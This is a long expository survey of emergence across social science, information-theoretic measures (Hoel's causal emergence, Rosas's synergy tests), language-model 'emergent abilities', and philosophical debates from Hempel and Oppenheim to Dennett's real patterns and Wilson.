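Joshua Epstein, an American modeller, helped to develop simulations of artificial societies. Drawing on models like Schelling's, he argued in a 1999 article that to explain a social pattern one must show how individuals following plausible rules could produce it. His motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." He criticised emergentists such as Alexander, who thought that people must accept some novelties without explanation. A beehive seems impossible to derive from bees, he argued, only if the description of a bee leaves out how it responds to other bees. In his view, a modeller who grows the hive from a full description has explained it.

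Epstein and colleagues applied this method to Long House Valley in Arizona, where Ancestral Pueblo farmers lived until about 1300. They gave simulated households rules for farming maize, moving and dividing, and estimated harvests from evidence about past climate. The simulated population rose and fell roughly as archaeologists think the real one did. But the real farmers all left, while the simulation suggested that the valley could still feed a smaller population, so something other than poor harvests probably drove the last of them away.

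Critics object that growing a pattern in a model is too easy to count as explaining it, since many different rules can produce the same pattern. Schelling's model produced segregation, for example, but the explanation of American segregation lies largely elsewhere. Epstein accepted this objection. He regarded growing a pattern as necessary but not sufficient for explaining it, and wanted researchers to test rival rules against evidence about how people behave.

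Epstein's motto can also be criticised for making simulation a necessary condition of explanation. A historian can explain a bread riot by a tripling of the price of bread without simulating anyone. Epstein could call this a half-way explanation, as Watkins would, but it is still an explanation. Modellers also often build social facts into their rules. A model whose simulated traders respond to prices and respect property has prices and property built in, so it does not explain them. Epstein argues convincingly that emergence need not be mysterious, but he does not show that every social explanation must start from individuals.

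### Sawyer's argument from many realisations

The American psychologist Keith Sawyer agrees with individualists about what exists and with Durkheim about explanation. He set out this position, which he called nonreductive individualism, in articles from 2002 and in *Social Emergence* (2005). It adapts Fodor's defence of psychology roughly as follows:

1. Societies consist only of individuals and their interactions.
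2. Social properties supervene on individual ones.
3. Very different groups of people can have the same social property, such as being a church or having an argument.
4. If these groups have nothing else relevant in common, no law about individuals can replace a law about churches.
5. Some social properties are therefore irreducible, and Sawyer thinks they can affect individuals.

The fourth step requires that the groups share nothing describable in terms of individuals, and multiple realisability does not guarantee this. Many different crowds of 100 will end up with everyone rioting. In all of these crowds, for every number n from 0 to 99, more than n people have thresholds of n or less. This condition is stated entirely in terms of individuals. Temperature also has many realisations, yet physicists derive its laws from the behaviour of molecules.

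Sawyer can answer that "church" has no such formula, which seems likely. A critic can reply, as Kim did about genes, that each kind of church can have its own reduction, though this would lose any generalisations that hold for all churches.

Kim's exclusion argument also applies to the fifth step, with the church in place of thirst. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 that social properties, too, can make a difference to an outcome. This would justify explanations in terms of institutions without assuming that anything exists beyond individuals and their relations.

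### Structures with causal powers

Margaret Archer, a British sociologist, thought that such positions concede too much. She also opposed Anthony Giddens, who held that social structure exists only in people's continuing activity, so that neither can come before the other. Archer replied that sociologists must separate structure from activity to study how each affects the other. In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), she described a cycle in which people inherit structures from earlier generations, act within them, and thereby reproduce or change them for later generations.

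One of her examples was a literacy campaign in which everyone who can read teaches someone else. If each reader teaches one person a year, the number of readers doubles annually. If half the population can read at the start, the campaign takes one year. If only 5 per cent can, it takes five, however determined everyone is. The starting point limits what the present population can achieve, but that population did not choose it, and many of the people who brought it about are dead.

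In 1999 the sociologist Anthony King replied that Archer had shown only that society is independent of any one person, not of all people. The structure each individual faces consists of other people, including those who lived earlier. In the literacy example, the initial structure is a fact about which individuals can read. The timing argument is good evidence that sociologists must take the past into account, but individualists can do that too.

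Dave Elder-Vass, another British theorist, gave a more precise account in *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (2010). He holds that a structure is a group of people in certain relations, and that it has an emergent power if the members would not have that power without those relations. His main example is a "norm circle", a group whose members support a norm and expect one another to do the same. If a norm circle supports queuing, someone who tells off a queue-jumper can count on others for backing, and most people don't try to push in.

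An individualist can answer that the people in the queue do all the telling off, and that the expectation of backing is in their heads. Elder-Vass replies that describing the people together with all their relations means describing the whole, so an explanation that includes the relations includes the structure without calling it that.

Elder-Vass is right that the relations are indispensable, but Watkins included them from the start. If a structure is the people in their relations, both sides can agree that it has effects. By Wilson's definition, a norm circle would be strongly emergent only if it could do something that its members, in those same relations, could not. Elder-Vass does not claim this, since he thinks sociologists can explain a structure's powers by how its members interact.

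## Attempts to formalise and measure emergence

What counts as new can depend on how a system is described, so some researchers prefer to calculate emergence. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, argue that philosophers usually ask what could be deduced in principle, which cannot be turned into a test for a particular model or data set. A numerical measure would also let researchers compare descriptions of the same system and choose the best one.

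The best-known attempt is by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who set it out with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). They used effective information, a measure Tononi had devised earlier.

### Effective information

Effective information measures how much a system's next state reveals, on average, about its present state when an experimenter has set the present state at random, with each possible state equally likely. It applies to systems that change in steps and whose present state fixes the probabilities of the next. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

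Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes a family of systems whose simplest useful member has four states. Three of them shuffle at random among themselves, and the fourth stays put:

| State set | Chance of A next | Chance of B next | Chance of C next | Chance of D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
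| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It takes two bits to pick out one of four equally likely states. If the next state is D, the experimenter must have set D, so the result reveals both bits. If the next state is A, B or C, the experimenter could have set any of those three. Picking out one of three would take another 1.585 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so the result has revealed only 0.415. D comes up a quarter of the time, which makes the average

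¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.81 bits

If A, B and C are treated as a single state, the experimenter sets this group half the time and D the other half. The group and D each always lead back to themselves, so the next state identifies which one the experimenter set, and the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls the gain of 0.19 bits causal emergence.

Hoel interprets the gain as extra causal power because he takes a strong cause to be both sufficient and necessary for its effect. State A is not sufficient for any particular next state, and it is not necessary either, since B or C could produce the same state. The group is both sufficient and necessary for its own recurrence, because setting the system to the group guarantees that the group comes next, and D never leads to it.

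Effective information is the product of a system's size, measured as the number of bits needed to pick out a state, and its effectiveness, which runs from 0 to 1. Grouping the states halves the size from 2 bits to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. Hoel compares this to the codes that engineers use to send messages reliably over a noisy line.

Grouping can also raise effective information in a system without randomness. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. Many states of this network lead to the same next state, so an observer cannot tell which of them came before. Grouping the gates raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3.

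Kim argued that micro causes make macro causes redundant. If Hoel is right, causes can be stronger at the macro level than at the micro level, even though the micro facts completely determine the macro facts.

### The choice of equal chances

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that Hoel was comparing two different experiments. The macro level's gain disappears when both levels get matching inputs. In the four-state example, the micro experimenter sets D a quarter of the time and the macro experimenter sets it half the time. If the micro experimenter also set D half the time, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the next state would reveal 1 bit at the micro level too. If the macro experimenter set D only a quarter of the time, the macro level would yield 0.81 bits.

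In *A primer on causal emergence*, a post in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel replied that matching the inputs would be absurd in practice. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light tries "up" and "down" equally often, and doesn't weight the trials by how many arrangements of atoms count as "up". He is right about how people test switches, but he is defending one way of running an experiment, and the 0.19 bits then measure how much more one experiment reveals than another. He also admitted that there was a stronger criticism, which is that nobody had shown that effective information is the best measure of causation.

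Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that giving each state an equal chance is an "artificial addition" to a natural system. Left alone, the four-state system never moves between D and the other states, so it may never behave as the experiment assumes. They conclude that Hoel's theory describes the emergence a system could show under ideal inputs, and that whether the system actually shows it is an empirical question.

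### Detail that grouping hides

A macro variable can also combine causes that have different effects. Eberhardt and Lee use the example of total cholesterol, which consists of two kinds that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind goes up. In Hoel's theory, setting a group means setting each of its members equally often and averaging the results, which gives a definite answer but hides the differences between the members' effects.

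In some small systems, merging states that behave quite differently raises the effective information. In one such system, state 1 stays put 70 per cent of the time and moves to state 2 only 10 per cent of the time, while state 2 stays put half the time and moves to state 1 40 per cent of the time. State 3 never changes. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the theory implies that researchers should merge them.

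Whether a merged description is better under Hoel's theory can also depend on the length of a step. In another of their three-state systems, merging two states raises the effective information from 0.28 to 0.31 bits over one step but lowers it from 0.052 to 0.049 over two. The merged description predicts its own future correctly in both cases, so it passes Carroll and Parola's test that coarse-graining and evolving must give the same result in either order.

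Eberhardt and Lee would merge only states that have the same effects, or nearly the same. This resembles Yablo's requirement that a cause should contain no unnecessary detail. How much can be merged depends on which effect is being considered. A goalkeeper who only needs to know whether the ball is going left or right can use a much rougher description of the kick than someone who wants to know exactly where it will land.

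Their rule also groups A, B and C in the four-state example, because those states have identical effects. Both sides therefore prefer the grouped description there, but they disagree about whether it contains extra causal power. The case for extra power looks weak. Setting the system to "A, B or C" means setting it to one of them, and the table of micro probabilities already implies that D will not come next. Grouping makes that fact easier to see and summarises the system better, but it doesn't add a cause.

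### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel has since revised the theory. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, drops the factor for size and scores each level by its effectiveness alone:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor, and 0 if every successor is equally likely. Specificity is 1 if all the possible next states come up equally often overall, and 0 if every state leads to the same one. Hoel then groups the states gradually and credits each level only with what it adds to the level before. For the four-state system, this gives:

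| Description | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A and B grouped | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C grouped | 1.00 | 0.42 |

In the earlier version, only the best level counted. In the new version, the micro level keeps some of the credit, and a system counts as more complex the more evenly its gains are spread over the levels.

Jansma and Hoel's *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the method from one sequence of groupings to all possible groupings. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight states in 4,140. A grouping counts only if it scores higher than every finer grouping beneath it. In the four-state system, five of the 15 qualify, namely the micro level, the three ways of pairing two of A, B and C, and the group of all three. Jansma and Hoel also designed systems in which only one macro level, out of 877 possible groupings, adds anything.

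Hoel still recommends setting every state with equal probability but says that emergence no longer depends on this, because the score can rise even when both levels have the same inputs. In the four-state system, if the macro experimenter sets D only a quarter of the time, the score is still 0.81, against 0.41 at the micro level. But both levels give the same 0.81 bits. The scores differ because the formula divides by the number of bits needed to pick out a state, which is two for four states and one for two, so part of the gain comes from having fewer states to tell apart.

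In his own paper, Hoel discarded groupings that did not preserve the micro behaviour. The problem of hidden detail has partly returned because Jansma and Hoel dropped this check. They said it made no significant difference to their results, but did not publish the comparison. Without the check, merging the two unlike states in Eberhardt and Lee's example raises the new score from 0.43 to 0.68, whereas it raised the old score only slightly.

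Hoel answers the charge that a summary is not a cause by arguing that a macro level can be reducible even though its gain in certainty is not. He grants that there would be no gain if the micro level had no uncertainty and no two states with the same effect. He thinks only a model of the whole universe could meet that condition, and nobody could intervene on the universe from outside. On this view, causal emergence occurs only in models that leave something out, which physicalists can accept. The view supports the idea that macro causes are often the ones that make a difference, but it doesn't give thirst any power to move an arm beyond the power the neurons already have.

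### Information that parts carry only together

Fernando Rosas and colleagues compare a whole with its parts taken one at a time. Their method begins by sorting the information that several sources carry about something else:

- **Redundant** information is available from more than one source. Two accurate clocks both tell you the time.
- **Unique** information is available from only one source.
- **Synergistic** information is available only from the sources together. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells you whether the results match.

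They apply this to prediction. The practical test that Rosas and colleagues proposed in 2020 works as follows:

1. Choose a macro feature of the system, such as the centre of a flock.
2. Measure how much its present value reveals about its next value.
3. Measure how much the present state of each part reveals about that same next value.
4. Subtract the total for the parts from the figure for the whole. If the result is positive, the feature is emergent.

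Suppose three lamps switch on and off at random, except that the number of lit lamps stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. Knowing whether the number is even now perfectly predicts whether it will be even next, which gives 1 bit of information. No single lamp gives any information about this, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Someone who can see all three lamps can still count them, so the test detects features that the parts do not predict separately. This is compatible with weak emergence. Shalizi's question about what "properties of the parts" includes also applies here, because the answer changes if one allows facts about the parts taken together.

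The test subtracts shared information more than once, and this error grows with the size of the group. If ten fish all carry the same 0.1 bits about where the school is going, the test subtracts those 0.1 bits ten times, for a total of 1 bit. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding back the shared information that the test subtracted too often. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups.

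The correction was tested on simulated flocks of ten Reynolds boids and on ten Japanese ayu fish swimming in a shallow tank. The macro feature was the centre of the group.

| Group | Original result | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids that do not avoid one another and circle tightly | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids with moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Boids with strong avoidance, which hardly flocked at all, scored 0.34, and the correction barely changed this.

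Correcting the double counting improved the measure, but the new numbers are harder to interpret. Sas and colleagues expected the fish to score above zero because they visibly school, so the positive result shows that the corrected measure agrees with that impression but doesn't test it independently. With every correction applied, the tightly circling boids scored highest, which the researchers had not expected.

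The correction also depends on how one measures shared information. Sas and colleagues defined it as the smallest amount of information that any one part carries. Two independent coin tosses have no information in common, but by this rule they share one bit about the pair of results, because each toss reveals one bit. If the fish carry different information in similar amounts, the method adds back too much.

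Rosas and colleagues call a positive result "causal emergence". They also have a related test for "downward causation", which the fish failed even after the correction. Both tests use observational statistics, and Hoel objects that these depend on how much a system happens to vary. In a ring of components that each copy the one before, every component fully controls the next. But if the ring always starts in the same state, observers learn nothing from one component about another, and the measure is zero. Sas and colleagues themselves caution that information measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms.

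### Macro levels that run on their own

In 2024 Rosas and colleagues offered a different account of emergence, "software in the natural world". A programmer can predict what a program will do without tracking the electrons in the computer. Rosas and colleagues look for natural systems with macro levels that are self-contained in this way. They use computational mechanics, which groups together the histories of a system that lead to the same predictions about its future. According to Quanta Magazine, they tested their criteria on neural networks and on systems like the Game of Life, and found the relationship between levels that the theory predicts.

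A macro level is self-contained, in the simplest sense, if knowing the micro details would not improve predictions of its future. The four-state system meets this requirement when A, B and C form one group, because knowing which of the three the system is in doesn't help predict whether D comes next. Eberhardt and Lee's merged states don't meet it, because the probability of moving to state 3 is 20 per cent from state 1 and 10 per cent from state 2, so someone who knows only that the system is in "1 or 2" predicts less well. The requirement rules out at least some of the groupings that effective information wrongly favours.

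Hoel objects that a self-contained level may contribute nothing. Putting every state of a system into a single group trivially passes both the test of being self-contained and Carroll and Parola's test. Being self-contained seems to be necessary for a useful macro level, but researchers still have to decide how much a level must predict to be interesting.

### Two frameworks from November 2026

Liu and Zhang point out that these measures can rank the same system differently. Two papers from November 2026 look for a common structure behind the measures.

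Wolpert and Krakauer (2026), in *The Logic of Emergence*, start from the observation that scientists seem to need different mathematical languages at different scales. The vocabulary of chemistry, for example, has no word for "gene". Wolpert and Krakauer use model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the structures their sentences describe. Their examples include the relations between genetics and chemistry, between psychology and neurobiology, and between collective behaviour and the laws governing individuals.

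In one formal framework, the sciences can stand in several partial orders at once, meaning orders that leave some pairs unranked. Anderson ranked the sciences in a single hierarchy, but on this account there may be no single hierarchy to find. Under another relation, which allows cycles, all the sciences might have to collapse into one. This result concerns what is possible, and it depends on the relation chosen. The framework does not measure how emergent something is.

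Liu and Zhang use category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows that connect them. They represent each description of a system as a category, and a coarse-graining as a functor, a map between categories that preserves how arrows combine. A coarse-graining then shows emergence if it meets three conditions:

- It is of a kind that the researchers have agreed to allow.
- It does more than rename things.
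- It improves some chosen attribute of the description.

The attribute in Liu and Zhang's definition of emergence can be effective information, but it need not involve causes or change over time. In one example, they reduce polygons with 81 corners to 9 corners by averaging neighbouring corners. This improves both of their measures of symmetry for one polygon, but for another it improves one measure and worsens the other. They also reduce two networks of 450 points to nine communities each. The communities are better connected than the original points in one network and worse connected in the other. Simplifying a system is therefore not enough for emergence on their definition.

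The definition makes every choice explicit, and Liu and Zhang accept that emergence then depends on the observer's choice of attribute and coarse-graining. The choice of attribute needs some restriction, since anyone who chose "having few parts" would find emergence in every simplification. Liu and Zhang leave it to each scientific community to decide which attributes are worth scoring, and this judgement replaces the one about what is new.

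### Sudden jumps in language models

Researchers who study language models have had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and listed tasks on which scores stayed low and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right independently. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 80 to 95 to 99 per cent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 to 90 per cent. This explains many jumps, but Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities appear only past a threshold in training, even on smooth scores. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie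 Mitchell argued that a jump is not enough to show emergence, and that researchers should look for compact internal variables that a network uses in place of its many details. By McKenzie's test, a network's ability to do arithmetic counts as novel however gradually the network learns it, because no single artificial neuron can do arithmetic. It remains hard to predict which abilities a larger model will gain, and someone who needs the whole answer to be right will still see a sudden improvement even if accuracy per digit rises smoothly.

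## Whether emergence is a real category or a convenient label

Anyone who measures emergence has to choose what to measure, which suggests that emergence may belong to our description of a system rather than to the system itself. This suspicion combines two questions. One is whether the things people call emergent, such as temperatures, flocks and pains, are real, and the other is whether they form a single kind. The answers can differ, as they do for weeds. Dandelions and bindweed are real plants, but a weed is any plant a gardener doesn't want, so calling a plant a weed tells a botanist almost nothing about its biology.

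### Emergent relative to a theory

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that nothing is emergent in itself. In their view, someone who calls a property emergent has to specify three things:

- **The parts.** The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules.
- **Which attributes of the parts count.** Two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts end to end and 1.5 volts side by side, so the voltages alone don't determine the total. But if every attribute counts, nothing is emergent, because one attribute of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen in the right way.
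- **The theory.** A current flows through a wire that joins copper and zinc in sulphuric acid. Someone can deduce this from facts about the materials and their arrangement only with a theory that covers batteries.

A property is emergent relative to these three choices if the theory and the chosen attributes of the parts do not entail it. On this account, "life is emergent" means roughly that present theories of microscopic structure do not explain large classes of biological facts. A property that is emergent today "may lose its emergent status tomorrow". Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that the idea of absolute unpredictability encouraged scientists to give up.

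Their best evidence was the periodic table. Broad had claimed that comparing other compounds with their elements would not reveal the properties of silver chloride. But in 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict a new element and several of its compounds, and in 1886 chemists discovered that element, germanium. This refutes Broad's claim that comparisons are useless, but not his claim about the archangel, who has to work from the structure of atoms alone. Mendeleev relied on samples of neighbouring elements, much as a perfumer can guess a new molecule's smell from the smells of similar ones.

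In *Emergence and Layers of Reality*, a 2024 podcast episode, Carroll asks whether a behaviour stops being emergent once someone derives it. Hempel and Oppenheim would have said yes, because they defined emergence as a relation between a property and a theory. The obvious objection is that publishing an explanation should not make emergence disappear. Physicists explained superconductivity in 1957, but their explanation did not change the metals.

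A more serious problem is that their definition leaves Broad's question open. Suppose the theory is the complete and true physics of particles, and the attributes include everything about the particles and their relations, except any that mention pain. Either pain follows from these or it does not, whatever anyone knows. So their account describes how scientists often use the word, but it doesn't show that strong emergence is impossible.

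### Levels in the map

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the different levels at which we describe things belong to our models, not to the world. He compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory it represents. In *Is Emergence Magic?*, a discussion among readers of *Emergence Spirals*, one reader quotes his example of a Boeing 747. Nobody can model the aircraft quark by quark, so engineers need a map that includes wings and airflow, but this "doesn't mean there's a multi-level territory." Yudkowsky says that, as far as physicists know, the true laws concern only the fields of elementary particles.

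Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Reductionism* describes a former naval gunner who said that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, so gunners must use Newton's mechanics. Yudkowsky replied that relativity gives the more accurate answer but may take too long to compute. Over a range of 20 kilometres, the two predictions differ by less than a millimetre. The gunner mistook a choice between two models for a change in the laws that govern the shell.

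Shalizi gives a related argument about supervenience, the view that there can be no macro difference without a micro difference. If this view is right, each micro state goes with exactly one macro state, so the macro state is a function of the micro state, as an average is a function of the numbers averaged. Shalizi thinks this is all reductionists ask for, so he is puzzled by philosophers who accept supervenience and reject reduction.

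The mathematics is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. On Chalmers's view, experience is also a function of brain states, but only because of laws beyond those of physics. Reductionists need the function to follow from the micro facts without such laws.

The main objection to the map view is that mapmakers cannot choose which maps will work. Carroll's example is a crumpled ball of paper that someone throws into the air and catches. To predict where it will land, the thrower needs little more than the position and velocity of its centre of mass, and perhaps the wind. Recording the temperature at a million points on the paper would give the thrower far more data but would not help them catch it. Carroll and Parola point out that discarding information about a system usually makes accurate prediction impossible. Whether prediction is still possible depends on the system, which is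 why the mapmaker cannot simply choose what to leave out.

Yudkowsky can agree that the territory has the structure that makes some maps work. He did not deny that there are rainbows, and he complained that people hear "there are no fundamental rainbows" as "there are no rainbows". The remaining disagreement is about whether to call that structure a level, and whether it makes a rainbow real.

### Real patterns

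In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter but are very useful to physicists. For contrast, he defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. That point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. Dennett used patterns to explain the difference.

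His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, that shows five black bars separated by white ones. Random noise then reverses some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead describe the bars briefly and list the exceptions. If the noise has reversed a proportion p of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

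Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A picture of bars made from 900 dots, some of them wrong, can be described by giving the bars and then recording which dots are wrong. Recording the wrong dots takes 73 bits if 1 per cent are wrong, 730 if 25 per cent are, and 900 if half are. With half the dots wrong, describing the bars saves nothing, and nobody can see them.

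People can also use a real pattern to make predictions. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Suppose Jones bets on the bars and is wrong a third of the time. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his method takes longer. On one-pound bets at even odds, Jones gains an average of 33 pence per bet and Brown gains 90. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones earns more. Dennett counts both patterns as real because both gamblers do better than chance.

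Recognising a larger pattern can greatly reduce the computation needed for a prediction. The Game of Life can contain a computer that plays chess. Someone who saw only cells would have to update trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps to find its next move. Someone who recognised the chess program could work out the best move instead, though this is riskier because the program may play badly or stray debris may break it. Dennett thought that we predict people in a similar way. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes towards them, but nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick and the chemistry of the nerves.

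Dennett holds that finding such a pattern also means finding a cause. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's criterion into a general account of existence in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). In the Mindscape interview *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity*, Ladyman credited Dennett with the idea that "to be is to be a real pattern". He and Ross require, roughly, that a pattern support predictions beyond the data it was found in, and that no other real pattern provide the same information with less computation. They judge this by what a physically possible computer could do, so human limitations don't matter.

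One of their examples is a supposed object made up of someone's left nostril, the capital of Namibia and Miles Davis's last trumpet solo. It is not a real pattern, because its three parts separately support every generalisation that it does. Electrons are real patterns. On this account, no one can dismiss a flock as "only a pattern", because everything else that exists is one too.

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, emphasises explanation as well as prediction. A tiger is a pattern in a huge number of particles, and it is real because zoologists explain and predict a great deal by referring to tigers. He applies the same reasoning to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If a measurement leaves a needle in a superposition of pointing left and pointing right, each part of the wave function contains a pattern that behaves like a needle, so he concludes that both needles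 are real. Critics doubt that a pattern in a wave function is a needle just because it behaves like one, and the same doubt applies to his criterion in general.

Shalizi defines emergence similarly. One set of variables emerges from another if the first is a function of the second and can be predicted more efficiently than the second, in a sense he makes precise with information theory. He proved that the thermodynamics of a simple gas emerges from its molecules in this sense, so temperature counts as emergent.

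### Whose interests decide which patterns count

Critics object that which patterns count depends on the observer's interests. Dennett partly accepts this. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a systematic interpretation of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. The two interpretations usually agree but sometimes predict different choices. When they differ, each is sometimes right, and neither man can find a way to use the results to improve his interpretation. Dennett concludes that there need be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct, and that the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

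Someone's interests can determine which pattern they use, but those interests don't make the pattern work. In an example Dennett borrows from Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, whereas an anteater needs to know only where the ants are dense. Both patterns help because of where the insects actually are. Dennett notes that people have got rich by selling astrologers' elaborate patterns but never by betting on them.

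The philosopher James McAllister argues that Dennett has no way to separate real patterns from unreal ones, so that if any pattern is real, all of them are. The picture of the bars supports this only in part. Before any noise, it has 500 black dots and 400 white ones. Describing it as "all black, with exceptions" takes about 892 bits for the exceptions, only eight fewer than listing every dot. In a picture a hundred times larger, the saving would be about 800 bits, so "mostly black" would clearly pass Dennett's test. "Alternating black and white columns, one dot wide" would fail at any size, because half the dots would be exceptions.

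McAllister's conclusion is therefore too strong if he means that the criterion excludes nothing. But the criterion admits some very weak patterns, and someone has to decide how large a saving is interesting. Ladyman and Ross's second condition helps, since anyone who knows about the bars can easily work out that the picture is mostly black. That condition is harder to apply to Ella, because neither interpretation contains all the information in the other.

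### Exactly two forms

Wilson holds that emergence is a feature of the world and has exactly two forms. She starts from how things appear, which she thinks we should accept unless there is good reason not to. For example, biologists classify organisms and state laws about them in terms that particle physicists do not use, and a tree remains the same tree while its particles change.

She then compares the causal powers of a feature with those of its physical base. There are four possibilities:

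1. The feature has exactly the same powers as its base. It then has no causal independence.
2. It has no powers. It is then epiphenomenal, and Wilson does not count it as emergent.
3. It has at least one power that its base lacks. This is strong emergence.
4. It has some of its base's powers but not all of them. This is weak emergence.

The list is logically complete because a feature whose powers differ from those of its base must either have a power the base lacks or lack one the base has. Wilson argues that the rival definitions of emergence, including those based on new laws, multiple realisability or difference-making, mostly describe ways of meeting one of these two conditions.

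But the list is complete by logic alone and would be complete even in a world with no emergence, so Wilson has to argue separately that some features belong in the last two categories. The list also depends on the assumption that causal powers are the right measure of independence, and someone who defines emergence by surprise will divide the cases differently. Carroll and Parola's four types are less of a challenge because they fit fairly well within her two.

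### The parsimony objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parsimony as the simplest challenge to weak emergence. It also applies to real patterns, if they are supposed to be things in addition to particles. The argument is roughly:

1. The fundamental physical facts fix all the others. Weak emergentists accept this.
2. A complete account of the fundamental facts therefore leaves nothing undetermined.
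3. Statements about cells and cats can be true because they refer to types of arrangement of fundamental things.
4. We should not believe in more things than we need.
5. We should therefore not believe in cells and cats as anything additional.

Wilson answers that critics have to show what is wrong with accepting the appearance that higher-level features exist. John Heil, for example, suggests that the word "red" does not refer to a higher-level property but tracks inexact similarities among lower-level ones. Wilson replies that these similarities might themselves be higher-level features, so Heil has not ruled such features out. She claims only that someone who accepts the appearances can consistently go on doing so, not that she has refuted reductionists. She suspects that some critics reject emergence because they value parsimony highly, not because they have found a particular fault in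 the idea.

Another reply is that parsimony should apply only to fundamental things. Someone who believes in bricks and accepts that stacked bricks make a wall does not need to posit anything further for the wall. This is a good defence of believing in walls and cats, but it weakens the claim that they are distinct from their parts. If weakly emergent things do not make a theory less parsimonious, it is hard to see in what sense they are something more than their parts.

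The objection has less force against Dennett. According to the Encyclopedia, critics instead treat higher-level phenomena as "coarse-grained patterns" in the physical world, and such patterns are close to what Dennett calls real. He declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism, because he thought the view was clearer than the label. Parsimony shows at most that a flock is not something in addition to birds and their relations. It does not show that there are no flocks, or that people only imagine the regularities in how flocks move.

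Strong emergence is different. If a brain did something that the laws of particles could not account for, the first step would be false, and physicists would need the extra power to explain it. Whether emergence is a real category would then depend on evidence, not on how many things people are willing to count as real.

### Four definitions and six cases

The things people call emergent can all be real without forming a single category. The table compares six cases under four definitions: the broad sense, Wimsatt's test for a mere sum, Bedau's weak emergence (derivable only by simulation) and Chalmers's strong emergence (not deducible even in principle).

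| Case | Broad | Not aggregative | Weak (Bedau) | Strong (Chalmers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brick's mass | No | No | No | No |
| Water's liquidity | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| A glider | Yes | Yes | Its appearance from a random start, but not its path when alone | No |
| A flock | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| A segregated city | Yes | Yes | Usually, for how it forms | No |
| Pain | Yes, unless particles feel pain | Yes | Only if physicalism is true | Disputed |

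The brick's mass is the only case on which all four definitions agree, and they agree only if we ignore binding energy and ask about mass in general, not about weighing more than a kilogram. Hempel and Oppenheim add that calculating the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms requires a law that weights add up. People forget that the sum needs a law because it is so familiar.

No case could get "yes" in all four columns, because weak emergence in Bedau's sense rules out strong emergence. If "emergent" covers both, it applies to properties that differ on the point that matters most to physicalists.

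The broad definition and Wimsatt's test give the same result for all six cases, but different results for the volume of mixed ethanol and water. That volume is emergent by Wimsatt's test because it is not the sum of the separate volumes, but it is not emergent by the broad definition because each liquid already had a volume.

Under Bedau's definition, whether something counts as weakly emergent depends on what one asks about it. If we know where everyone in a city lives, we can find out whether it is segregated by counting neighbours, but to find out whether a mixed city will become segregated, we may have to simulate every move. We can calculate a flock's present shape directly from the birds' positions, but usually not its shape in ten minutes. "Weakly emergent" therefore describes a relation between a starting point and an outcome better than it describes a city or a flock.

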